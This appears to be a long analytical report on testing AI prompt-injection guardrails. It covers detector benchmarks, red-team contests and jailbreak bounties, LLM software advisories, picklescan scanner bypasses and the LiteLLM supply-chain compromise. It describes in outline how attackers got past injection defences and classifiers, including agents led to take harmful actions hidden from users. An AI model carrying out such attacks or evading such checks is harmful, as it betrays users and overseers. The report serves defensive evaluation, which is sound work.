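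The researchers' best detector had an F1 score of 0.988 on the ordinary test and blocked only about 1% of the harmless prompts in it. It blocked 31% of harmless prompts taken from public conversations about subjects such as security or AI instructions, and 48% of harmless prompts the researchers wrote to resemble attacks. The two higher rates come from deliberately difficult prompts and don't predict the false-alarm rate of an ordinary shop's AI assistant. They are more relevant to a software company whose customers ask about passwords, permissions and system settings every day.

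Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. The researchers tried thresholds across the whole range for their own three detectors, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while blocking no more than 10% of the security-related prompts from public sources. With F1 that high, the lowest average false-alarm rate was about 23%. In one run they examined closely, the best detector was confidently wrong about roughly a third of the difficult harmless prompts, giving them scores of 0.9 or higher.

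The published detectors had different weaknesses. The table shows their results at the default settings, so the differences partly reflect where each maker set the threshold.

| Detector | Ordinary attacks caught | Disguised attacks caught | Security-related harmless prompts blocked | Harmless prompts in changed formats blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 86% | 91% | 22% | 45% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94% | 97% | 80% | 100% |
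| PromptGuard 2 | 37% | 32% | 15% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 42% | 48% | 18% | 22% |

DeBERTa-PI had the highest detection rates but blocked nearly everything that looked like a discussion of security. PromptGuard 2, which is part of LlamaFirewall, caught only 37% of the ordinary attacks. This doesn't directly contradict Meta's results, because Meta counted attacks that succeeded against an agent, while Shire and Kim counted texts that the classifier flagged, including attacks that a language model might have ignored anyway. Shire and Kim also treat PromptGuard 2 as a general safety classifier that Meta didn't train only for prompt injection. Still, it would probably disappoint a developer who installed it as the only protection against injection.

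The researchers' own detectors caught between 97% and 99% of the attacks that used disguised text, but the test was easier because their training data included the same kinds of disguise. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the detectors would catch other kinds.

Unfamiliar subjects led the researchers' detectors both to miss attacks and to block harmless requests. One detector caught nearly all attacks in medical, legal and financial text, but only 44% of those in requests about computer code. Another caught most attacks in legal text but blocked 25% of the harmless legal requests, compared with 5% of the harmless prompts in the ordinary test. The same detector could therefore cause very different problems for a law firm and a software company.

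Shire and Kim also tried to reduce false alarms by training two of their detectors on additional harmless prompts that resemble attacks. This nearly eliminated false alarms on the difficult prompts they had written themselves, but left many on the security-related prompts from public conversations. Even a good-faith fix that works on a benchmark can therefore leave most of the problem in real traffic.

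### Fixed lists and adaptive attacks

LatticeFlow, Young, and Shire and Kim all used fixed lists of attacks. None of them adapted the attacks to what a guardrail blocked.

A fixed list of prompts lets testers compare guardrails on exactly the same prompts, or rerun the list after every update to see whether detection has become worse. The test also takes few resources, and other people can repeat it. Shire and Kim published digital fingerprints of their test files so that anyone can confirm they are using the same version.

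Adaptive tests are harder to repeat, and their results are harder to compare. If one guardrail fails after an hour and another after a week, the second may be stronger, or its attackers may have been less experienced. But only adaptive tests resemble what a determined attacker does. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences and found that most failed against attacks adapted to them.

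A guardrail's detection rate on a fixed list of attacks still helps predict how well it will stop careless attackers who copy old prompts from the internet, and they may make most of the attempts on an ordinary application. A guardrail that stops them can be worth installing even if a specialist could get past it. The shop with the refund assistant would also need a limit on refunds that doesn't depend on the guardrail.

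A low score on a fixed list of attacks is more conclusive than a high one, because attackers don't need to adapt to a guardrail that misses two thirds of a reasonable list.

### What a credible detection report contains

A benchmark report should give results for attacks written after the maker finished training the guardrail, and say who wrote them and when. Publishing the prompts lets others repeat the test, but it also lets makers train on them. One solution is to publish a digital fingerprint of the test file beforehand and the prompts after the results are out. Anyone can then confirm that the testers didn't change the prompts, but the next test will need new ones.

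A benchmark report should give a guardrail's false-alarm rate at the same threshold as its detection rate, along with the number of harmless prompts tested. By the 3/n rule, testers need about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms to support a rate below 0.1%. The prompts should resemble intended users' requests, and testers should report results for the difficult ones separately. A single accuracy or F1 score isn't enough, because it depends on the mix of prompts in the test.

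A report on an adaptive test should state how much effort the attackers made and whether they could see the guardrail's scores or weights. A small project can get such a test through a public attack contest.

A benchmark report should include the exact weights, the threshold and the instructions given with each prompt. Young ran five guardrails with seven different sets of instructions. Qwen3Guard's accuracy changed by only one percentage point, but accuracy for Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% with the same weights. The report should also include how the testers handled answers that weren't a clear verdict, since an application might treat them as approval.

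Someone other than the guardrail's maker should choose the attacks and run the test, and the report should say who paid for it and whether the maker could have stopped publication. Independence doesn't guarantee a good analysis, as the different mixes of prompts in Young's test show. It helps if the testers publish enough figures for others to find such problems.

A team can test an open guardrail on its own traffic without anyone's permission. The team can run a month of past requests through the guardrail on a private machine and read a sample of what it flags. If attacks are rare, the share of requests that the guardrail flags will be close to its false-alarm rate on that team's traffic, which no public benchmark can measure.

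## Red-team contests and bug bounties

A public attack contest is one way to test a defence against attackers who adapt. The contest runs for a set time and rewards the best entrants, while a bug bounty pays for each accepted report. Either can serve as a field experiment if the organisers record how many people tried, how much effort they made and what reward they were offered.

The table covers five such events. A universal jailbreak is a single prompting method that gets a model to answer most of the forbidden questions in a field.

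| Event | People | Recorded effort | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's email challenge, first round | 621 registered | 370,724 attempts | $10,000 in prizes | The best teams solved 36 of 40 levels |
| The same, second round | 218 more registered | 90,916 attempts | $6,000 in prizes | Nobody broke the combined defences on the stronger model |
| Gray Swan's agent contest | 464 took part | 271,588 attempts | $40,000 in prizes | Entrants broke all 13 models |
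| Anthropic's bounty | About 183 active | About 4,720 hours | $95,000 paid | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public demo | 339 took part | Over 300,000 chats | $55,000 paid | One universal jailbreak |

### Microsoft's email challenge

In LLMail-Inject, entrants attacked a simulated email assistant. Anyone with a GitHub account could enter, and the best team won $4,000, according to *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) from Microsoft's security response centre (MSRC).

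Each entrant wrote an email to the assistant's owner. To solve a level, the email had to reach the assistant, get past the defence and make the assistant send a specified message to a specified address. Entrants knew which defence they faced, and there was no penalty for failed attempts. They couldn't read the assistant's replies, but they could see on the site which steps had worked.

The 40 levels combined four scenarios, two language models and five defences. The first defence was Prompt Shield, Microsoft's commercial classifier. The second, TaskTracker, checked a model's internal activity for signs that its task had changed. The third used a language model as a judge, and the fourth, spotlighting, marked the emails as data so that the assistant wouldn't treat them as instructions. The fifth combined the other four.

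Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMail-Inject* that fewer than 1% of first-round attempts succeeded completely. Yet two teams, one of them a single person, each solved 36 levels (MSRC, *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, 2025). The low success rate mostly reflects how often people failed while they were learning. Someone who installs one of these defences needs to know whether a persistent attacker will eventually get through, so the share of teams that eventually succeeded is more useful than the share of attempts that did.

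In the scenario where the attacker also had to extract a figure from another email, 60% of the teams that tried beat the classifier on GPT-4o-mini, the stronger of the two models. The shares were 53% for spotlighting, 44% for TaskTracker, 32% for the judge and 17% for all the defences together. Across all scenarios, successful teams needed an average of 89 attempts to beat the classifier and 506 to beat the judge. These averages leave out teams that gave up, so they understate the effort a typical team would need.

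For the second round, Microsoft strengthened the defences and blocked close variants of the earlier attacks. Nobody then broke the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini. The round's 24 levels received an average of about 3,800 attempts each, though not necessarily evenly, because entrants chose which levels to attack. The prizes were also smaller, and fewer new people joined. The scoreboard listed three teams that had beaten the combined defences in one scenario on Phi-3, the weaker model. Users who put the same filters in front of another model therefore can't rely on the GPT-4o-mini result.

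With the challenge's settings, the combined defences also wrongly flagged 10% of 1,000 real business emails from the energy company Enron. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider that rate too high for practical use without further adjustment.

Microsoft published the attacks from the contest, so others can test new defences on them. Meta's SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, failed against 32% of these attacks, compared with fewer than 5% of those in older benchmarks.

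### Gray Swan's contest with 13 models

The security company Gray Swan AI ran a three-week contest on AI agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The UK AI Security Institute and several model developers sponsored the contest, and some of the developers' employees co-wrote the paper. The organisers hid the models' names from the entrants to prevent favouritism.

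An attack succeeded if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it, though a few of the 41 scenarios required only one of these. Entrants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers an earlier and larger contest, with 1.8 million attempts and about 60,000 successes, also about 3%.

The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants still found at least one working attack against Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios. At a rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is about 39%.

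The number of successes rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts. It should have levelled off if entrants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses. However, entrants could reuse an attack that worked, so the successes don't represent 8,648 different weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios and on several models. Four of the groups each came from one person. The most important results of a contest with hundreds of entrants may therefore depend on whether a few particular people take part.

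Entrants saw the conversation before they wrote their attack and knew exactly which action to trigger, which real attackers often don't. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their figures an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks. That claim is too strong, because real attackers might be more skilled, have more time or stand to gain more than a share of $40,000.

### Anthropic's bounty and public demo

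Few makers of open guardrails have documented an attack programme as well as Anthropic has for its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard a closed system. The classifiers are meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden topics.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty that Anthropic ran through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 became active. The researchers estimated the total hours participants spent from usage logs and participants' own reports, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

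Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many answers it contained. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six.

One report had seemed to answer everything, but the researchers traced this to an error in how they had installed the system. The error let a short stretch of text reach the user after the filter had already triggered, so they didn't count the report as a jailbreak. That makes sense for testing the detection claim, but in a real product the dangerous text would still have reached the user.

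The filter also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the test provides little evidence about a version people could use. Sharma and colleagues later built a more practical version, but bounty participants never attacked it.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal. He thought that an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still expose worrying gaps. He is clearly right when an attacker needs only one dangerous answer. Anthropic reasoned that a non-expert would need reliable help with many steps, and a partial jailbreak is much less useful if that is true. Willison's concern applies to most users of an open guardrail, since a single wrongly approved refund or leaked key is already a loss.

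In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demo with eight questions to the public for a week. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* lists prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal one. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The questions and prizes differed from those in the bounty, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the demo showed within weeks that the bounty wasn't proof that this kind of filter had no universal jailbreak.

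### Later versions of the classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later systems. Paid attackers tried to get each system to answer eight questions. The paper calls an attack high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the normal detail. In the paper's table, a universal break is an attack that gets answers to all eight.

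| System | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Universal breaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newer build of the original design, with separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

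The production version faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. It refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so its result didn't come from blocking nearly everything, as the first prototype's may have.

Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the most robust of the four. It had the lowest rate of high-risk breaks per attempt, but one break is too few to establish a ranking. If it had been as easy to break as the third system, 198,000 attempts would have produced at most one high-risk break about 48% of the time, and even at the first system's rate, about 12% of the time. The calculation treats attempts as independent, which they aren't, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

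Participants in the third system's bounty found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find some, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty result was good evidence that casual and moderately skilled attackers would fail, but not that specialists would.

### What an unclaimed prize shows

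An unclaimed prize shows that nobody who tried succeeded in the time they thought the prize was worth. A specialist who values an hour at $100 and sees a 10% chance of winning $15,000 has an expected gain of $1,500, enough to justify 15 hours of work. A criminal who values an hour the same and has the same chance of stealing $1 million through a company's gateway could justify 1,000 hours.

Many people also attack systems out of curiosity or to build a reputation. Participants in Anthropic's first bounty earned about $20 per hour on average, excluding the roughly $3,000 paid for answering surveys. Security firms charge far more, so the money alone doesn't explain how much effort Anthropic got. An unknown project offering the same money may get much less effort, because breaking its tool brings little fame.

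A contest or bug bounty that nobody attempts provides no evidence about a tool's security, and a project that has received no reports usually can't tell whether anyone tried. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a competent person examines the tool, and that this person would find and report a serious flaw half the time if one exists. The project would then receive no report 95% of the time even if the tool had a serious flaw. If the probability of a flaw was 50% to begin with, receiving no reports would lower it to only about 49%.

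Registrations are a poor measure of how many attempts were made, since fewer than half of the people Anthropic invited became active. The organisers of these contests could count attempts because every attempt went through their servers. But attackers can practise on an open guardrail in private, so the logged attempts may greatly understate their effort.

### Rewards and new entrants

Bounties also tend to lose participants over time. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) studied 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne. It found that a person's chance of finding another flaw in the same software falls quickly with each one found, and that owners can hardly raise rewards fast enough to compensate. Researchers therefore have good reason to move to new programmes, where the easy flaws remain.

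Project owners want as many participants as possible because different people bring different skills, but a larger crowd also means more competition for each reward. The findings suggest that a project gets more from attracting new people than from paying the same ones to continue. They also suggest that when a bounty receives few new reports, researchers may have left for easier targets, though the code may also have few flaws left.

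The study predates language models that can search code. A person with an AI agent can now try many programmes with little extra effort, which may weaken the preference for new ones. They can also easily send reports that nobody has checked.

### What reports cost the people who read them

A developer needs one to eight hours to review a vulnerability report, according to *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026). The guide, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation published in May 2026, draws on the experience of maintainers and security engineers. If one report in 20 is real, a maintainer spends 20 to 160 hours on reviews for each real flaw, before starting the repair. Some false reports take less time, but a fluent one with invented details may take longer to dismiss than a short, honest mistake.

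The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports because of this problem. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the bounty had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000 from 2019 to January 2026. The share of reports that proved real fell from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. Stenberg hoped that without money, people would have less reason to send reports they hadn't checked. The project still accepts security reports.

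The rewards came to a little over $1,000 per confirmed vulnerability, which was cheap compared with an audit. That figure excludes the maintainers' time, which was the greater burden.

AI-assisted reporters have also submitted many valid reports. Stenberg himself praised a list of problems that the researcher Joshua Rogers found in curl with AI tools in 2025, which led to dozens of fixes. Aniszczyk and colleagues saw the quality of reports improve markedly a few months into 2026. Quality seems to depend mainly on whether someone verifies a finding before sending it, so a ban on AI assistance would also exclude good reporters.

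Better reports can still be duplicates, because many people now run similar tools on the same code. Aniszczyk and colleagues describe a dozen people reporting the same flaw at around the same time. Each report may be correct, but those after the first add work and little information.

To reduce the burden, the guide recommends that projects:

- publish a private address for reports and state what an acceptable report must contain, such as the affected code and a demonstration of the flaw;
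- say whether and how contributors may use AI;
- publish a threat model that also lists unsupported configurations, so that maintainers can quickly decline reports about them;
- consider requiring a proposed patch;
- use language models to help sort reports and find duplicates.

The guide also recommends that reporters supply tests and disclose their use of AI. Its recommendations come from practice, and it includes no measurements of how much time they save. Requiring a demonstration is probably the most useful, since a maintainer can run it. Requiring a patch is more doubtful, because it could deter someone who has found a real flaw but doesn't know the code well enough to fix it, and because patches written by AI agents often pass every test but are still wrong.

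Funders can also pay maintainers instead of the people who find flaws. GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* describes a fund that gave 50 projects $10,000 each, a three-week course and access to security experts. Each project receives $6,000 during the course and the rest at checks after six and twelve months. OpenClaw, which had closed most of its "critical" reports as invalid, used the programme to write a plan for handling incidents and to audit its automated build steps. GitHub's evidence is praise from participants, and it doesn't compare them with projects outside the programme. Still, a project that can't process reports gains little from receiving more of them, and $10,000 equals the whole prize pool in the first round of LLMail-Inject.

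### Contest, bounty or commissioned red team

A commissioned red team is a group of specialists whom the owner hires to attack a system.

| | Contest | Bug bounty | Commissioned red team |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earns money | Doing better or being faster than others | Each accepted report | Working time, whatever the result |
| What attackers examine | Scenarios the organisers prepared | Whatever seems likely to pay | Parts agreed with the client |
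| What outsiders can learn about effort | Often the number of attempts | Often only the number of reports | Days worked, if the client publishes them |
| Who decides on publication | The organisers | Usually the owner | Usually the client |

Contests and bounties reward finding flaws, so participants have little reason to spend a week examining a difficult component and report that they found nothing. A hired team can do that, so if a gateway's most dangerous part is the code that stores keys, its owner can pay specialists to concentrate on it. A crowd may look for easier flaws elsewhere. But a hired team has only a few people, and it may want the client to hire it again.

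Contests mainly test the detection claim, and bounties for ordinary software flaws test the code claim. Neither usually tests the release claim unless the rules let participants examine how the project builds and publishes its packages.

Organisers also differ in how much they publish. Microsoft released every attempt in LLMail-Inject and nearly all of the defences, so outsiders can check the analysis, but attackers can study the same data. Gray Swan gave each developer the attacks on that developer's models and gave the full set only to the British and American government institutes. The public received the test environment and 95 attacks that had worked on one open model but on none of the closed ones. Withholding the rest limits misuse, but outsiders have to trust the organisers' figures for the closed models.

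Owners can also run bounties before a release. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to attack classifiers the company hadn't yet deployed. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers systems already in use, partly to test whether the company's monitoring detects the attacks. A small open-source team could copy the pre-release bounty by freezing a version of its guardrail, running a contest on its own server for a few weeks and publishing the number of attempts along with the result. Unlike a standing bounty, the contest would have an end date, and software could score most of the attempts if the team defined success as precisely as Microsoft did.

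## Flaws and compromises observed in deployed tools

Makers of open-source tools usually publish a notice when someone finds a serious flaw in a released version or tampers with a package. These notices describe failures in software that people were using, so their relevance doesn't depend on how realistic a test was. But they cover only flaws that someone has found and reported.

### 295 advisories for software that uses language models

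In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. They searched for terms such as "gpt", "langchain" and "mcp", then read the documentation of the 133 affected packages. Language models were the core purpose of 84 packages, including LiteLLM, and these packages accounted for 226 advisories. Another 16 packages, such as databases that often store text for language models, accounted for 34. The other 33 packages had little to do with language models.

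Most of the flaws were of kinds that programmers have known for decades. An advisory can list more than one weakness.

| Weakness | What an attacker can do | Times listed |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection | Get the program to execute the attacker's text as code | 24 |
| Command injection | Add instructions to a command that the program sends | 22 |
| Unsafe loading of saved data | Run code when the program opens a file, as with pickle | 22 |
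| Operating-system command injection | Run commands directly on the machine | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting | Run a script in another user's browser | 19 |
| Path traversal | Reach files outside the permitted folder | 18 |

The researchers found no new class of coding mistake specific to language models. This supports the code claim, because ordinary auditors and scanning programs can already look for the known kinds. But about 20% of the advisories were rated critical and another 45% high, and about 20% had no fix when the researchers collected the data.

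Two researchers also labelled a random sample of 100 advisories with OWASP's ten risks for applications that use language models. Prompt injection applied to 18 and excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs) to 20. The most common label, supply chain, applied to 44. It covers weaknesses in any component that other software depends on, so it doesn't imply that attackers had tampered with a package. It most often appeared together with operating-system command injection, an ordinary coding mistake.

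Advisories provide very little evidence about whether a tool detects attacks as claimed. If a guardrail misses a new attack, its maker will usually treat the miss as normal and publish no advisory. A guardrail that detects 40% of attacks could therefore have no advisories at all.

### How many known flaws have an effect

Scanning an application's dependencies can produce hundreds of warnings. *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (Ji, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines how many of them matter when an agent is working.

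Researchers first built tasks to trigger 52 known flaws in agents' tools and the libraries behind them. In 51 cases, the flaw had a real effect on security, such as exposing a file that the tool shouldn't have read. They then scanned five programs that run agents, including Goose and OpenCode, as part of an open-source research system.

| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Dependency entries scanned | 5,941 |
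| Entries with a known flaw | 117 |
| CVE numbers attached to them | 303 |
| Cases in which normal functions could reach the flawed code | 25 |
| Cases with a confirmed effect on security | 9 |

To confirm an effect, the researchers ran the same task with the flawed and repaired versions of a library, keeping everything else the same. They looked for behaviour that occurred only with the flawed version and that the repair was meant to prevent. The nine cases involved only five CVE numbers, because several of the agent programs used the same libraries. Fewer than 2% of the 303 flaws on the scanner's list therefore had a confirmed effect.

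The other flaws may still be harmful, because the researchers tried particular tasks and different inputs might have triggered more of them. The percentage also doesn't measure how often the five would cause trouble in everyday use, because the researchers set up the conditions each flaw needed. Still, the result supports the suspicion that counts of vulnerable dependencies, such as those in the Ada Logics review of 25 AI projects, greatly overstate the immediate danger.

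In five of the nine cases, the flaw's effect appeared in the text the model received. Three of these were caused by a flaw in Requests, a common Python library for contacting websites. It made the program use a stored login it shouldn't have, and the login ended up in the next request to the model. In the other four cases, the flaw created or changed files outside the permitted folder, and the tool's output didn't show this. A guardrail that reads only prompts, tool results and replies couldn't have detected these changes.

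### Why a long list of flaws can mean close scrutiny

The number of advisories alone doesn't show how many flaws remain in a tool. Suppose two gateways each have 20 serious flaws. Outsiders examine the first closely and find 16, but few look at the second and they find only two. If both makers fix everything reported, the first gateway has 16 advisories and four remaining flaws, while the second has two advisories and 18 remaining flaws. A user who picks the gateway with fewer advisories gets the worse one. But the first gateway could also have started with 200 flaws, and then 184 would remain after the same 16 advisories.

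OpenClaw, the open-source agent, has received 109 reports marked critical, and its maintainers closed all but 14 as invalid. Many of the people who send such reports have presumably at least looked at the software or run a tool on it, and OpenClaw has since had a professional audit as well. An agent with no reports may have received none of this attention. But the maintainers have an interest in closing reports, so an outsider who wanted to rely on their verdicts would have to read a sample of the closed reports.

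How people found the flaws and what happened afterwards are more informative. Several advisories from a commissioned audit, all with fixes, are better evidence that a tool can be trusted than one advisory that followed an attack. Repeated serious flaws in the same component suggest a weak design, even if the maker fixes each one quickly. A lack of advisories is the hardest result to interpret because it may only mean that nobody has looked for flaws, as was probably true of the 12 projects without advisories in the Ada Logics review.

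### Three picklescan flaws that let harmful files pass

A scanner's failure to detect a threat can itself be a vulnerability. Three public notices from 2025, CVE-2025-10155, CVE-2025-10156 and CVE-2025-10157, described how an attacker could prepare a harmful model file that the scanner picklescan failed to flag. The file's code could then run when someone loaded the model. The security firm JFrog found the flaws, which affected versions up to 0.0.30, and the maintainer fixed them in version 0.0.31.

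The flaws made the detection claim false for certain files. They didn't require tampering with picklescan or give an attacker a way into the scanner. A company that had checked its models with version 0.0.30 would have to scan them again after installing the new version, because a file that passed the old version might fail the new one.

The notices show that outsiders studied picklescan closely enough to defeat it and that the maintainer then fixed it. There is no evidence of either for most small tools. The notices don't show what share of malicious files picklescan misses, because researchers looking for a way past a scanner stop when they find one.

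### From an altered scanner to LiteLLM

The release claim failed for LiteLLM in March 2026. The attack began with another security tool, Trivy, an open-source scanner that searches software for known flaws. According to Trend Micro, a security company, thousands of projects run Trivy in their build pipelines, the automated steps that test, package and publish a program. Such a scanner needs to read almost everything on the build machine, including settings and memory, so attackers who alter it can read the same data.

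According to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), attackers with stolen credentials published a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. They also changed 76 of the 77 version labels on the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service, so that the labels pointed to malicious code. A project could therefore receive the attackers' code without changing its own settings. Over the next four days, the attackers used credentials they had stolen to alter dozens of JavaScript packages and then tools from Checkmarx, another security company.

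LiteLLM's pipeline also ran Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, gives the company's account of what went wrong. The pipeline hadn't pinned Trivy to an exact version, so it fetched an altered copy. All steps of the pipeline shared one environment, which held the long-lasting keys for publishing LiteLLM, so the altered scanner could read those keys and send them to the attackers.

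On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and 13 minutes later they uploaded version 1.82.8. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that they did this directly, without using the project's pipeline. The malicious code in the first version ran when a program loaded the gateway. In the second version, it also ran every time Python started on the machine, even if no program used LiteLLM. The code collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

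Dholakia and Jaff report that nobody had pushed malicious code to the main branch, the project's official current source, so an auditor could have read every line of it that morning and found nothing wrong. The company's security certificates couldn't have revealed a bad package either. But an auditor who examined the pipeline before the attack could have found all three weaknesses, because none was hidden.

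Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the attackers also controlled a maintainer's GitHub account and used it to change unrelated projects. The source code may therefore have stayed clean partly by luck, and it was reasonable for the company to check the main branch instead of assuming it was safe.

A common installation check didn't help either. Python's installer can compare a package's hash, or digital fingerprint, with the one PyPI lists, which detects files altered after publication. But the attackers had published the malicious packages with LiteLLM's real credentials, so PyPI listed the correct hashes for them and the check passed.

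### How a user noticed and how long the packages were available

Callum McMahon of FutureSearch was testing an add-on for the code editor Cursor when his computer ran out of memory. The add-on had installed LiteLLM because another component needed it. The malicious code started a new copy of Python, and each new copy ran the code again and started another. McMahon traced the problem to the new package and reported it publicly at 11:48 UTC.

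According to Snyk, the attackers hadn't intended this effect. Without their mistake, the packages would probably have stayed available for longer. McMahon was competent and could read the suspicious file, which gives some support to the argument for open code, but he looked only because his machine had stopped working.

The attackers then tried to suppress the warning. At 12:44 they flooded the GitHub discussion with 88 comments from 73 accounts in under two minutes, and used the maintainer's account to close it. Users opened a second discussion and continued on other sites. A project's reporting page is of little use to people trying to warn others while an attacker controls the account that manages it.

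LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, while Snyk says they were available for about three hours, until roughly 13:38. If LiteLLM is right, PyPI acted about half an hour before McMahon's public report, which is possible if someone had warned PyPI privately. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check whether they were affected. That window is the longest, so it is the safest one for users deciding whether to replace passwords and keys.

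Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the gateway with everything it needs to run, weren't affected. LiteLLM attributes this to the image's pinned dependencies. People who installed the source directly from GitHub weren't affected either.

### Estimates of how many organisations lost secrets

In August, researchers examined data stolen in the attacks. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that the security firm Hudson Rock found an archive of 433,909 files, linked to 2,488 business domains. Another firm, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack may have exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines. CloudSEK cautioned that exposure doesn't prove anyone broke into those organisations, according to ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever*.

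The figure of 434,000 pipelines is probably a mistake. It is almost exactly the number of files in Hudson Rock's archive, and one pipeline can produce many files. SOCRadar, a third security firm, gives the same number as a count of captured files. The OECD entry *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*, labeled "AI generated", repeats the pipeline figure without giving a source.

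LiteLLM's share of the damage is also much smaller than the headlines suggest. SOCRadar found that 95% of the affected organisations were already in the data before the malicious LiteLLM packages appeared. If that is right, only about 125 of the 2,500 organisations first appeared on or after 24 March. Most of the others had presumably lost their secrets through Trivy or another tool in the same series of attacks. Some of them may have lost more through LiteLLM, so 125 isn't an upper limit on how many it affected. All three firms sell security services and benefit from attention to large incidents, but they have no obvious reason to shift the blame from LiteLLM to Trivy.

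### Which step each new defence would have stopped

LiteLLM stopped publishing new versions after the March attack and rebuilt its pipeline. The first release from the new pipeline, 1.83.0, came out on 30 March. Each of the main defences the company adopted or planned would have interrupted the attack at a different point.

| Defence | Step it would have stopped | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
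| Pinned dependencies | The pipeline fetches the altered Trivy | The pin is only a label that attackers can move |
| Isolated build stages | Trivy reads the publishing keys | The malicious code runs in the publishing stage itself |
| Short-lived credentials | The attackers use a stolen key later, from their own machine | The attackers control the pipeline that receives new credentials |
| Signed releases | Users install a package that didn't come from the pipeline | Users don't check, or the pipeline signs a malicious package |

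**Pinned dependencies.** Pinning a dependency to a version label does not guarantee that its code stays the same. Attackers moved nearly all the labels for Trivy's GitHub add-on, so a project that had pinned it to a label could still have received malicious code. Pinning to a hash avoids this, because any change to the code changes the hash. LiteLLM planned to use hashes and to wait for a set period before adopting new versions. The attack on LiteLLM came five days after the one on Trivy, so a one-week wait would have kept the altered scanner out of the pipeline.

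LiteLLM moved its tests, security scans and publishing into separate environments, so a malicious scanner would not find the publishing keys in its own. This is probably the most valuable of the four changes, because it limits the damage any tool in the pipeline can do, even one that nobody suspects.

**Short-lived credentials.** With PyPI's "trusted publishing", a project stores no permanent key. The build service sends PyPI a signed statement identifying the project and the running pipeline, and PyPI issues a key that soon expires, so an attacker who copies the key has little time to use it.

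A developer signs a release with a private key, and users check the signature with the matching public key. LiteLLM now signs its Docker images with a tool called Cosign, but the attackers in March tampered only with its PyPI packages. Signed Docker images wouldn't have protected people who installed those packages. Signing the PyPI packages would have helped if the attackers hadn't been able to get the signing key and users had checked the signatures.

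### Clean packages that contained a serious flaw

LiteLLM also checked its earlier releases. It downloaded each package, searched it for traces of the attack and compared its contents with the corresponding source on GitHub. Twenty PyPI releases passed, and the company published a list of "verified safe versions" with their fingerprints.

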